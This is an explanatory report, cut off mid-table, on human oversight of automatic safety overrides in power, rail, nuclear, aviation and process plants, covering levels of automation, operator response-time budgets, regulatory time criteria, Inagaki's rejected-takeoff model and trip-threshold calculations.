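# Human oversight of automatic emergency overrides in power, transport and industrial control systems

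## What an automatic emergency override is

An automatic emergency override is an action a safety device takes on its own to prevent harm, against or in place of normal control or a human command. For example, a relay disconnects a power line after a tree falls on it. A train's onboard computer applies the brakes because the driver is going too fast to stop at the next red signal. A nuclear power station's protection system shuts down the reactor when the pressure passes a limit. Nobody approves the action at the time, and the person in charge often learns of it only when it is under way or over.

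That person is the operator, who may be a control-room engineer, a pilot or a driver. The safety controller is the device or program that detects the emergency and acts, and a trip is an automatic shutdown or disconnection. Most safety controllers in service apply fixed rules, not learned models, to a few measurements.

An automatic emergency override handles an emergency that the designers foresaw and that may leave a person too little time to respond. Designers cannot foresee every event in a system's lifetime, so someone on site has to handle the ones they missed, as Inagaki (2005) explains in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*. That person watches a process that mostly runs itself. *Supervisory Control Systems* (US National Research Council, 1983) reported that over fifteen years, automation had left more and more operators with a great deal of responsibility and hardly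 any work.

### Normal control and the safety controller

Normal control and emergency overrides both work in a loop. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, describes a controller that sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller contains a process model, which is its stored picture of the process's state, and a control algorithm, which selects an action based on that model. Sensors supply the feedback, and actuators, such as valves, brakes and switches, carry out the action.

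Normal control makes small corrections all day to keep the process where the operator wants it, while the safety controller may do nothing for years and then make one large move. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this distinction for power reactors in *Item A-47*. The control systems hold the plant within set pressures and temperatures during startup, power operation and shutdown, and the NRC does not rely on them for safety functions. The protection systems trip the reactor when measurements pass their allowable limits, and start the emergency cooling of the core.

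Engineers keep protection separate from control because a fault in normal control may cause the emergency. If one computer both regulates pressure and monitors for excessive pressure, a single bad sensor can defeat both functions. Separation is therefore one of the criteria the NRC uses to review reactor trip systems. However, NRC guidance accepts a combined design for most research reactors and other nuclear facilities that generate no power, on the grounds that the risk to the public is small either way.

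A **protective relay** detects faults on a transmission line, such as a short circuit, which draws far more current than the line normally carries. Sensing devices measure the current and voltage, and the relay compares the measurements with its settings. If they match the pattern of a fault, the relay energises the trip coil of a circuit breaker, which opens and cuts off the line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid. Its *Project 2007-17 Definition of Protection System* (2012) includes the relay, the sensing devices, the communication links, the station's batteries and the wiring up to the trip coil. The batteries matter because the relay has to work when the ordinary supply may be failing.

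All this happens in a fraction of a second. In one scheme, relays at the two ends of a line coordinate over a communication channel. If the channel fails, a relay may trip without the usual signal for a short window, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds, according to the glossary of the PSRC, a committee of relay engineers. A person needs about that long just to press a button when a light comes on.

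**Train braking.** On a line with automatic train protection, sensors on the train measure its speed and position, and equipment on the track or a radio link supplies the distance to the point where it must stop. The on-board computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time. If the train exceeds that speed, the computer releases the air from the brake pipe, which applies the brakes along the whole train. The computer decides very quickly, but the train takes much longer to stop. A train running at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and slowing steadily by 1 metre per second every second needs 40 seconds and 800 metres.

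The protection system in a pressurised-water reactor is one example of an automatic emergency override. It compares measurements such as pressure, temperature and neutron flux with set limits. An automatic shutdown, or trip, cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds. This stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, so cooling has to continue long afterwards and the operators have hours or days of work to do.

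In all three loops the safety controller responds to its process model, which can be wrong, for example because a sensor fails or its signal arrives late. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* works through the example of a train-door controller whose model includes the position of the doors, the motion of the train and whether anyone is standing in the doorway. Each of these can also have the value "unknown", so a designer has to decide what the doors do when the controller has no usable reading of whether the train is moving.

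The operator also has a process model, usually called a mental model, which goes out of date as soon as an override changes the process. Until the operator learns of the override, they make decisions based on the plant's earlier state.

### The ten levels of automation

The best-known scale distinguishes levels of automation by how much the operator knows, and when. It goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table paraphrases the version that Inagaki reproduces from Sheridan's later work and includes the level that Inagaki and his colleagues added.

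| Level | What the computer does | When the operator learns of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The operator decides and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The operator decides and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The operator decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Before it |
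| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes within a set time | Before it |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out at once | As it begins |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | Afterwards, on asking |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the operator | Afterwards, or never |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | The scale provides for no report |

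Only levels 5 to 9 matter for emergencies. Suppose a chemical reactor is overheating and the feed valve needs to be closed. At level 5, the system displays a message proposing this and closes the valve only if the operator agrees. At level 6, the message includes a countdown, and the valve closes at zero unless the operator objects. The screens might look almost alike, but if the operator has left the room or is busy with forty other alarms, the valve closes only at level 6. The countdown is a veto window, during which the reactor continues to heat.

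At level 7, the computer closes the valve first and then always tells the operator. This arrangement is called report after action, and its safety is the subject of this report. At level 8, the computer also closes the valve, but it tells the operator only if asked, and an operator who suspects nothing has no reason to ask. At level 9, the computer decides whether to tell the operator at all. An operator who isn't told might see the temperature falling, attribute it to an earlier adjustment, and open the feed further.

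A well-known aviation case shows how automation can cause harm when it acts silently, though the case involved normal control rather than an emergency override. In 1985, a Boeing 747 lost an engine at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. According to Inagaki, the autopilot countered the resulting swing by lowering the left wing, but didn't explicitly show the crew how much it was correcting. The pilots were watching their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled right and dived, and he regained control at 9,500 feet.

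Inagaki, Itoh and Moray introduced level 6.5 in 1997 to prevent automation surprises, in which a machine does something its operator did not order and cannot explain. At this level, the controller announces each action as it carries it out. The operator has no chance to refuse, but the announcement explains the sudden braking or valve closure. Inagaki reserved the level for emergencies in which the automatic action is essential for safety.

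One system can also change levels as an emergency develops. Inagaki's example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) for combat aircraft. When the aircraft is heading for the ground, the system first gives a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot pulls up hard, the system does nothing more, which Inagaki classes as level 4. If the pilot does not respond, the system takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre itself, which he classes as level 6. Level 6 fits only loosely, because the pilot prevents the takeover by flying the manoeuvre rather than by vetoing the system's action.

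That looseness points to a general complaint that such scales describe finished designs but give little help in making them. An engineer who knows that a shutdown system sits at level 7 cannot tell from that whether level 7 was right, how soon the report must come, what it must contain, or whether the operator can undo the action.

A single number also combines tasks that designers automate separately. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. For example, the airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS automatically gathers and analyses the positions of nearby aircraft and selects a climb or descent, but the pilot has to fly it. TCAS is therefore a warning system and not an emergency override.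 The paper also proposes criteria for choosing levels, chiefly the effect on human performance, then factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions. This partly answers the complaint, but designers would use the criteria to choose a level and the scale only to record it.

### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

A level of automation also doesn't show whether the action is the right one. Engineers can examine that with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method described in the *STPA Handbook*. They name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control loops, look for control actions that could lead to a hazard, and then work out how each could happen. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) includes flawed assumptions, missing requirements, human error and faulty software among the causes the method can help anticipate.

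The *STPA Handbook* lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. Its worked example is an aircraft's autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes automatically on landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff.

- The action is absent when needed: the crew has armed the autobrake, and it does not brake after landing.
- The controller gives the action when it leads to a hazard: the autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff.
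- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order: the brakes come on too long after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long: the autobrake lets go before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed.

An action can be stopped too soon or continued too long only if it is continuous, like braking. A relay's command to open a breaker doesn't qualify because it ends as soon as the relay gives it. Giving the wrong amount of an action counts as giving a hazardous action, so braking too weakly or on only one side falls in the same category as braking during takeoff.

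A false trip occurs when an emergency override fires and there is no emergency. A missed emergency occurs when the override fires too late in a real emergency, or not at all. The power industry uses "misoperation" both for a protection system that acted when it should not have and for one that failed to act as it should.

Whether an action is unsafe depends on the circumstances. Braking protects an aircraft at the end of a runway but endangers it late in a takeoff, when it is moving too fast for the crew to stop safely. Slides on STPA from Japan's IPA, a public agency for information technology, describe a chemical reactor in which it is hazardous for the computer to close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open. The same command is not necessarily hazardous when the catalyst valve is closed.

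An accident can also happen without any part breaking. Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. During the descent, the touchdown sensors on the legs sent a momentary signal, and the software shut down the engines, as designed. The craft hit the surface at about 80 km/h. According to Thomas, every component met its requirements. Separate tests of the sensors and the software could have passed without revealing the fault.

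### Override, countermand and bypass

An override is always the safety controller's own action. An operator can reverse or block an override that has started, which is called a countermand, or switch off all or part of an override in advance, which is called a bypass.

On a train, the override occurs when the computer applies the brakes. A driver countermands it by releasing the brakes while the computer is still commanding them, if the design allows that. If the design has a veto window, the driver can veto the override by cancelling the braking before it begins. A technician bypasses the override by isolating the equipment before departure, perhaps because a sensor is faulty.

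A driver who countermands an override is judging a particular situation and may have good evidence that the computer is wrong about it, whereas a technician who bypasses a safety system gives up protection against emergencies that have not happened, including ones nobody has in mind. A bypass is also easy to forget, because the process behaves the same whether the safety controller is disabled or is working but has nothing to do. The NRC's rules that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island specifically require plants to indicate when a safety system is bypassed or inoperable.

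Other authors use these words differently. In a 2016 student project on Tesla's Autopilot by Diogo Castilho and Megan France, which Thomas presents in his slides, "override" means the driver's steering command against the automation, the reverse of its meaning here. In the *STPA Handbook*, pilots "bypass" an automatic brake controller when they operate the brakes directly in an emergency. In this report's terms, they would countermand the controller if it had already begun an emergency override and they acted to stop it.

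## Deciding whether the action must come before the report

A system that acts before it reports takes away the operator's chance to refuse, so the designer needs a reason for choosing that order. The usual reason is that the emergency develops faster than a person can respond. The designer can check this before building anything by estimating how much time the emergency leaves and how long operators take to respond.

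### The time budget

The time budget is the time from the start of a dangerous deviation until harm occurs, minus the time needed to detect the deviation and carry out the remedy. Within that time, the operator has to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do.

Suppose cooling fails in a chemical reactor and the vessel will rupture after 60 seconds. The sensors take 5 seconds to detect the failure, and the remedy, closing the feed valve and letting the reaction die down, takes 15 seconds. That leaves 40 seconds between detecting the failure and having to start the remedy.

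Suppose also that half of all responses come within 30 seconds. This looks comfortable, but response times vary a great deal and the slow ones can be very slow. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Its two parameters are the median, $m$, and a measure of spread, $\sigma$ (sigma). With a median of 30 seconds and a sigma of 0.8, about two-thirds of responses take between 13 and 67 seconds. The share that comes too late for a budget $B$ is

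$$P(\text{late}) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(B/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a budget of 40 seconds, the fraction in brackets is 0.36, and 36% of responses come too late. A design that waits for the operator's approval would fail in more than a third of these emergencies, even though the typical operator answers with ten seconds to spare.

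With a veto window, a late response cannot delay the remedy, because the valve closes unless somebody objects. If the window is 20 seconds, the remedy is complete 40 seconds after the cooling failed, but only 31% of operators will have responded before the window closes, so the rest cannot stop a false trip. A 40-second window would give 64% of them time to respond, but the remedy would then finish at the moment the vessel ruptures.

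With 600 seconds until harm, the budget is 580 seconds and only about 0.01% of responses come too late. The table shows how the result changes between these cases, and when response times vary more than the designer assumed.

| Time until harm | Time budget | Too late if sigma is 0.8 | Too late if sigma is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 40 s | 36% | 41% |
| 120 s | 100 s | 7% | 16% |
| 300 s | 280 s | 0.3% | 3% |
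| 600 s | 580 s | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The spread hardly matters when time is short, but with ten minutes available it changes the answer by a factor of more than sixty. A designer who relies on the operator in a slow emergency therefore depends on an estimate of the rare, very late responses, which are the hardest to measure. The formula also leaves out operators who never respond. If the operator is asleep or out of the room in one emergency in a hundred, the true failure rate is about 1%, however much time is available.

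Response times also depend on what people have come to expect. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment in which twenty students drove with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but can brake only gently. For seven trials, they received an alert whenever the car ahead braked too hard for the system to cope. In the next trial, the car braked hard but no alert came, and the students responded significantly later. An engineer who measures response times with a working alarm can't assume they will be the same when the alarm fails.

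### How much time engineers allow an operator

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants make a similar calculation under the name of process safety time. In IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in these industries, this is the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, if the safety system does nothing. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimated it by dividing the distance to the danger point by the speed of approach:

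$$\text{process safety time} = \frac{\text{value at which harm occurs} - \text{alarm setting}}{\text{rate of change}}$$

Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a plant that recovers xylene. In one scenario, the loss of refrigerant makes the gas leaving a compressor heat up from its normal 62°C. The alarm is set at 80°C and the compressor's design limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute, for example, it would reach the limit ten minutes after the alarm. Real processes rarely change at a steady rate, so they then checked their estimates in a dynamic simulation of the plant.

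They measure the time from the alarm, while IEC 61511 measures it from the failure, which comes earlier. An engineer who measures from the failure and forgets to subtract the detection time will overestimate how long the operator has to respond. Kenexis, a consultancy, reports that the IEC 61511 committee is replacing the term with "maximum equipment response time" because practitioners have misused it.

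To count an alarm as protection, an engineer has to show that the operator can detect the problem, understand it, decide and act before the process safety time runs out. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems, recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for this. Akintoye and Harrow simulated overheating gas, excess pressure in the column and a falling liquid level. They found that all three scenarios left far less time, and concluded that the alarms could not count as a layer of protection. The alarms would still sound, but the plant's safety case would have to rely on automatic protection.

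*Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, divides process safety time into the time before the process reaches the trip setting and the time left for the automatic system to respond. Setting the trip later gives the operator longer to deal with the alarm but leaves less time for the valves to close.

Having enough time to respond is only one condition for relying on an alarm. The usual criteria require a layer of protection to be specific, auditable, independent and dependable, and *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* applies them together with the alarm-management standard ISA-18.2. Nuisance alarms and floods of simultaneous alarms make the operator's response less dependable. Akintoye and Harrow recount that at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a failed level sensor kept the high-level alarm from reaching the operator. A separate switch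 should then have shut off the flow automatically, but it failed too, and the tank overflowed, leading to an explosion.

Where there is enough time to leave the decision to the operator, he or she can diagnose a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown (*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time*, 2017). A simple trip cannot do this, because it responds the same way to high pressure and to a sensor that wrongly reports high pressure.

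Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a nuclear plant's safety systems to start automatically for faults that need action in less than about 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) describes how inspectors check a plant that relies on manual action. The plant's engineers first calculate the deadline, the last moment the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. They then estimate how long the crew needs to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response. They may count on the crew to act only after that time or 30 minutes, whichever is longer, and the crew must finish before the deadline.

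Suppose the crew is ready after 12 minutes and needs 5 more to carry out the action. The engineers still have to assume that the action starts at minute 30 and finishes at minute 35. They can therefore accept a deadline at minute 40 but not one at minute 25, even though the crew would probably have finished by minute 17.

The 30 minutes is meant to keep the plant from depending on people just after the event starts, when they are under stress, facing many alarms and most likely to make mistakes. ONR explains that it is not a measurement of how long operators take. Because the concern is mistakes rather than lateness, a nuclear designer would still have to automate the action in the example with 600 seconds until harm, even though almost every operator responds in time. The lognormal calculation misses this concern because it counts every prompt response as a success, even one based on the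 wrong diagnosis.

Regulators also measure the time from different starting points. ONR counts from when the operator can see that the plant needs protective action, while the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that caused the problem. In 2008, a reviewer of a white paper in the NRC's files asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests a minimum of 60 minutes for work outside the control room.

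ONR accepts shorter times where the operator has little to work out. Its example is a crane driver, who is already engaged in the task, can recognise the few possible faults and can remedy any of them by stopping.

The United States began looking for a similar criterion in 1978. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, some plants then relied on operators to rearrange the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe break, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, gave designers timing tests. If an action failed the tests, the plant needed an automatic system or a redesign. As in Britain, the times were minimums that the design had to allow, and they included deliberate margins.

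In 1995, the NRC's staff proposed to settle the question by endorsing the standard's 1994 edition. The agency's independent advisers on reactor safety objected that the standard's technical basis was not available for review, and the staff agreed to consider alternatives. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants calculate, validate and keep track of the time limits on manual actions. A plant that does this has evidence about its own crews, unlike one that relies on a general figure such as 30 minutes.

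Pilots have far less time. When the collision-avoidance system TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, the other aircraft is typically 15 to 35 seconds from its closest point, and the crew should respond within 5 seconds. A warning of high ground ahead comes 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. Inagaki notes that drivers may get only a few seconds' warning of a collision.

Five seconds is 360 times shorter than 30 minutes, but the pilot's task is also simpler. TCAS has already selected the manoeuvre, so the pilot only has to make a movement practised in training, whereas a reactor crew may have to find out what has broken. A designer who is short of time can therefore sometimes keep the human decision by making it simpler. However, the 5 seconds is only the response time that procedures expect. It corresponds to the deadline in the vessel example and does not show how many pilots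 miss it.

### Inagaki's model of the rejected takeoff

A takeoff can leave even less time. If an engine appears to fail while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the crew should stop if the aircraft is below a decision speed called V1, and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. According to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), the pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and pull back the throttles.

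Inagaki built a probability model to work out who should make this decision. In the model, the sensor can give a false alert, and the pilot may judge an alert correct, judge it false, or hesitate. A pilot who hesitates follows either a trustful policy, treating the engine as failed, or a distrustful one, treating it as working.

The model includes three kinds of loss:

- The crew stops when it should have continued.
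- The crew takes off when it should have stopped, and has to dump fuel and make an emergency landing.
- The crew starts to stop after V1, and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway.

Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert for each decision-maker, weighting the loss from each outcome by its probability. How the decision-makers rank depends on when the alert comes.

| When the alert comes | Who can start to stop before V1 | Expected loss, lowest first |
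|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and computer | Distrustful pilot, trustful pilot, computer |
| Near V1 | Computer, and a pilot who doesn't hesitate | Distrustful pilot before trustful pilot; the computer's place varies |
| Almost at V1 | Computer only | Distrustful pilot before trustful pilot; the computer's place varies |
| Too close to V1 to stop | Neither | Computer, distrustful pilot, trustful pilot |

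Adjacent options in this ranking can also tie. At low speed, the pilot does better than the computer despite making mistakes, probably because a pilot will recognise some false alerts, while a computer that follows the alert will abandon the takeoff for every one.

At the other end, continuing is right whether or not the engine has failed, and the computer continues. A pilot can only match it or do worse. If $q$ is the probability that the pilot tries to stop, the pilot's extra expected loss is

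$$q \times (\text{loss from an overrun} - \text{loss from continuing})$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of pilots try to stop and that an overrun is as bad as 500 emergency landings. The extra loss is then about ten emergency landings per alert. Even a small chance that a pilot will try to stop is enough to favour the computer, because an overrun is so much worse than an emergency landing.

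Inagaki concluded that the pilot should make the decision at low speed, and the computer should make it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the rate of false alerts, the pilots' accuracy and the size of the losses, so a designer needs real figures for the particular aircraft.

He also considered a less drastic remedy. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots can misinterpret it. In the model, the pilot and the computer had equal losses in the last phase if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead. Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. The clearer messages helped, but some aircraft still overran the runway when the pilots had full authority, while none did when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff.

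This supports the model, but only for the emergency it describes. Inagaki acknowledges that a burst tyre, a bird strike or a fire can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure. A computer that continues the takeoff relies on the aircraft being able to fly. If a collision has damaged the wings as well as an engine, the pilot may have a good reason to stop that the computer cannot detect.

### Operators who do not act

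Some operators have enough time to respond but do nothing, perhaps because they have collapsed or fallen asleep. This is a reason to let the system act without approval even in a slow emergency, as automatic ground-collision avoidance does when the pilot does not respond.

Automatic action may also be needed when the operator is conscious but inattentive. Inagaki and Furukawa simulated a driver who had stopped paying close attention because the cruise control had worked well for a long time, and who was then faced with the car ahead braking hard. They compared a warning alone, a warning followed by automatic braking if the driver did not respond, and a warning with immediate automatic braking. Significantly more accidents occurred with the warning alone. The result depends on how they modelled the driver's attention, but the experiment with the twenty students suggests that people come to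 rely on such systems.

An operator may also be too busy. Rouse, an early researcher on this kind of automation, argued in 1988 that people who had the capacity to instruct and monitor an automatic aid could probably do the task without it. Laboratory results are mixed. In studies reviewed by Inagaki, Harris and colleagues found that tired people were less likely to switch on automation when they should have, and that letting the computer switch it on worked better when the workload could change suddenly. Hancock and colleagues, however, found that people managed their resources more efficiently when they made the choice themselves. These experiments tested multitasking rather than emergencies, so they support automatic action mainly for sudden overload.

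Reluctance is harder to overcome by allowing extra time. An operator who shuts down a plant causes a certain and visible loss to prevent an accident that might not have happened. If the readings are ambiguous, the operator may spend another ten minutes looking for a reason to keep running. ONR tells its inspectors to consider the pressure from an action's safety significance, rarity and commercial impact, and it wants training to emphasise the decision itself.

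An automatic trip moves the shutdown decision to the design stage, when nobody is losing production. Commercial pressure can return later, for example when managers ask for a higher trip setting or a bypass. But engineers can examine a proposed change to a setting over several weeks, whereas a hesitating operator has to weigh the same costs alone at night.

### Final authority and approval in advance

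Charles Billings and David Woods, who studied how people work with automation, held that a human must keep final authority over it. There are good arguments for this principle, known as human-centred automation. Computers fail because of faulty hardware, software errors and bad data. If a computer can act on its own authority, operators may have to monitor it constantly while doing their own work. People can also improvise when something happens that the designers did not foresee.

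Inagaki interprets the principle as ruling out both a veto window and report after action, because both let the computer act without anyone's consent. Applied strictly, the principle would require approval for every action. The operator would have final authority, but in 36% of the emergencies in the 60-second example, the vessel would rupture before they made a decision.

Atkins (2009), in *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, proposes a compromise in which the operator keeps final authority until the risk becomes grave. The automation then overrides the operator only to restore a safe state. It waits until the last moment when this will still work and, if there is time, warns the operator first. In the vessel example, the automation would wait the full 40 seconds after detection, which leaves no margin for a valve that closes slowly. Adding a margin would leave the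 operator less time to act.

In reply to Billings and Woods, Inagaki suggests that people can exercise their authority earlier, by approving life-saving actions beforehand so that automation may take them without an explicit command. His example is an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had extended the speed brakes, panels that increase drag, to descend faster. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied maximum thrust, but nobody retracted the brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both maximum thrust and speed brakes.

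The argument works well for Cali because the pilot would be approving a clear rule that the speedbrakes retract if the crew applies maximum thrust. A pilot can understand this rule, think of exceptions and accept it. Permission to take "life-saving actions in an emergency" is much broader, since it does not specify what counts as an emergency, how far the action may go or how many false trips the operator has agreed to tolerate.

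Even when an instruction is specific, a system can carry it out in a way that nobody intended. One example, which involved normal control rather than an override, is the Airbus A330 that crashed during a test flight at Toulouse in 1994. The crew had set the autopilot to level off at 2,000 feet, and it calculated the manoeuvre while both engines were at full power and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute. The crew then reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure, after which the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet a minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve the original rate, and this mode had no limit on how far it could raise it. The nose reached 31.6 degrees and the aircraft was close to stalling before the captain disconnected the autopilot, too late to recover.

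It also matters who gives the approval. A pilot who trains with a protection system and then chooses to fly with it has given it fairly full approval. A control-room operator usually inherits trips that designers selected, managers paid for and a regulator accepted, perhaps before the operator was hired. Many car owners will never learn exactly when their car brakes by itself, and the driver behind hasn't agreed to it at all. In most of these cases, "approval in advance" means that an institution authorised the action. That can be legitimate, but it doesn't preserve the authority of the person at the controls, which Billings and Woods wanted to protect.

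A person can approve automatic action closer to the time it may be needed. The Aegis naval weapon system, as Inagaki describes it, has a manual mode, a mode in which the operator must press the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave too little time for a person to act. An officer who selects the automatic mode because of a particular threat makes a more informed decision than one who accepts the system when the ship enters service. Similarly, a plant could require the shift supervisor to confirm, before an unusual operation, which automatic actions are enabled.

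None of this covers an event that nobody foresaw. If an override fires in such an event and causes harm, it would be unfair to blame an operator who had no time or means to stop it. The people who authorised the override should answer for drawing its conditions too widely, or for leaving them unchanged after earlier false trips. They therefore need to learn of every action, including the harmless ones, in enough detail to tell whether they had meant to approve it.

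## Setting the trigger between missed emergencies and false trips

Whoever authorises an override accepts that it will sometimes be wrong. A designer can reduce false trips by requiring stronger evidence before the override fires, but the override will then miss more real emergencies. The right balance depends on how likely an emergency is, given the measurements, and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

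### The threshold for firing

Let $p$ be the probability that the emergency is real, given what the sensors show. $L_{\text{false}}$ is the loss from a false trip, such as lost production and wear from a sudden shutdown. $L_{\text{miss}}$ is the extra loss if the override stays idle in a real emergency. Firing has an expected loss of $(1-p)L_{\text{false}}$, and not firing has an expected loss of $pL_{\text{miss}}$. Firing is therefore better when

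$$p > \frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}}+L_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed emergency and a false trip would cause equal losses, the override should fire when an emergency is more likely than not. If a missed emergency would cause 1,000 times the loss of a false trip, the override should fire when the probability of an emergency exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

Suppose a safety controller detects 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when nothing is wrong. If one check in 100,000 coincides with an emergency, ten million checks include 100 emergencies. The controller detects 99 of them, but it also activates falsely about 10,000 times. Only 99 of its about 10,099 activations are genuine, so $p$ is 0.98% and about 99% of activations are false.

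The override should still fire, because 0.98% is almost ten times the threshold. If a false trip causes one unit of loss, the 10,000 false trips and the one missed emergency cause 11,000 units in total. Without the override, the 100 emergencies would cause 100,000.

The conclusion depends on estimates that may be poor. If emergencies were ten times rarer, $p$ would fall just below the threshold and the controller would do slightly more harm than good. The result would be the same if a missed emergency were only 100 times as harmful as a false trip. Few plants have seen enough emergencies to measure their frequency within a factor of ten.

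The frequency of checks also affects how often false trips occur. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per check means a false trip about every six weeks if the controller checks once an hour, but every 17 minutes if it checks once a second. Designers can require a dangerous reading to persist over several checks, which filters out brief glitches but leaves less time to respond to a real emergency.

A designer usually adjusts the trip setting, which changes both error rates at once. Suppose temperature readings average 80°C in normal operation and 90°C in an emergency, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C in both cases. The table uses the same frequency of emergencies and the same costs as before.

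| Trip setting | False trips in 10 million checks | Missed emergencies out of 100 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85°C | 62,100 | 0.6 | 62,700 |
| 86°C | 13,500 | 2.3 | 15,800 |
| 87°C | 2,300 | 6.7 | 9,000 |
| 88°C | 300 | 15.9 | 16,200 |

The best of these settings is 87°C, although it misses about one emergency in fifteen. If a missed emergency were as harmful as 10,000 false trips, 86°C would be best. A designer who finds either miss rate unacceptable needs a better measurement, because changing the setting reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

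### When people stop trusting the override

The threshold formula treats every false trip as a separate, fixed loss and leaves out what operators learn from them. In a 1995 laboratory experiment, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to an alarm about as often as it had proved true. An override works without anyone responding, but an operator who has seen 99 false trips for every genuine one has a reason to countermand the next one or bypass the system.

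A bypass causes a far greater loss than a false trip. In the first example, the total loss was 11,000 units with the override working and 100,000 without it. If the operators bypass it 10% of the time, the expected loss almost doubles, to 19,900 units.

Suppose a less sensitive controller detects only 90% of emergencies but gives a false alarm in 0.01% of checks. In ten million checks, it causes 1,000 false trips and misses ten emergencies. Under the formula, the total loss is again 11,000 units, so the two designs are equal. However, operators of the less sensitive controller see a tenth as many false trips, and about one activation in twelve is genuine. If that makes them less likely to bypass the controller, the less sensitive design is better.

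Designers cannot easily estimate how many more bypasses each additional false trip will cause. They can at least record how often operators bypass or countermand an existing system, and include the lost protection when comparing trigger settings. Otherwise the comparison will favour sensitive triggers that people later switch off.

### Redundant sensors and voting

Extra sensors can reduce missed emergencies, false trips or both, depending on how many must signal an emergency before the override fires. In a one-of-one arrangement, a single sensor can fire the override, as in the flight-control system behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In a one-of-two arrangement, either of two sensors can fire it. A two-of-three arrangement requires signals from any two of three sensors.

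Engineers measure missed emergencies by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the override does not work when an emergency comes. If each sensor develops hidden, dangerous failures at a rate $\lambda$ and technicians test and repair it at intervals of $T$, a sensor that fails between tests stays failed for half the interval on average. The probability that one sensor is out of action is therefore about $\lambda T/2$. When either of two sensors can trigger the override, it misses an emergency only if both have failed. At time $t$ after a test, the probability of this is about $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda T)^2/3$ over the interval. When two of three sensors must agree, the failure of any two disables the override. Three sensors contain three such pairs, so the probability is about three times as high.

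Sensors also fail by falsely signalling an emergency, at a rate $s$. A one-of-two arrangement gives twice as many false trips as a single sensor. A two-of-three arrangement trips falsely only if a second sensor gives a false signal while the first is awaiting repair, which takes a time $R$.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | False-trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | $\lambda T/2$ | $s$ |
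| One of two | $(\lambda T)^2/3$ | $2s$ |
| Two of three | $(\lambda T)^2$ | $6s^2R$ |

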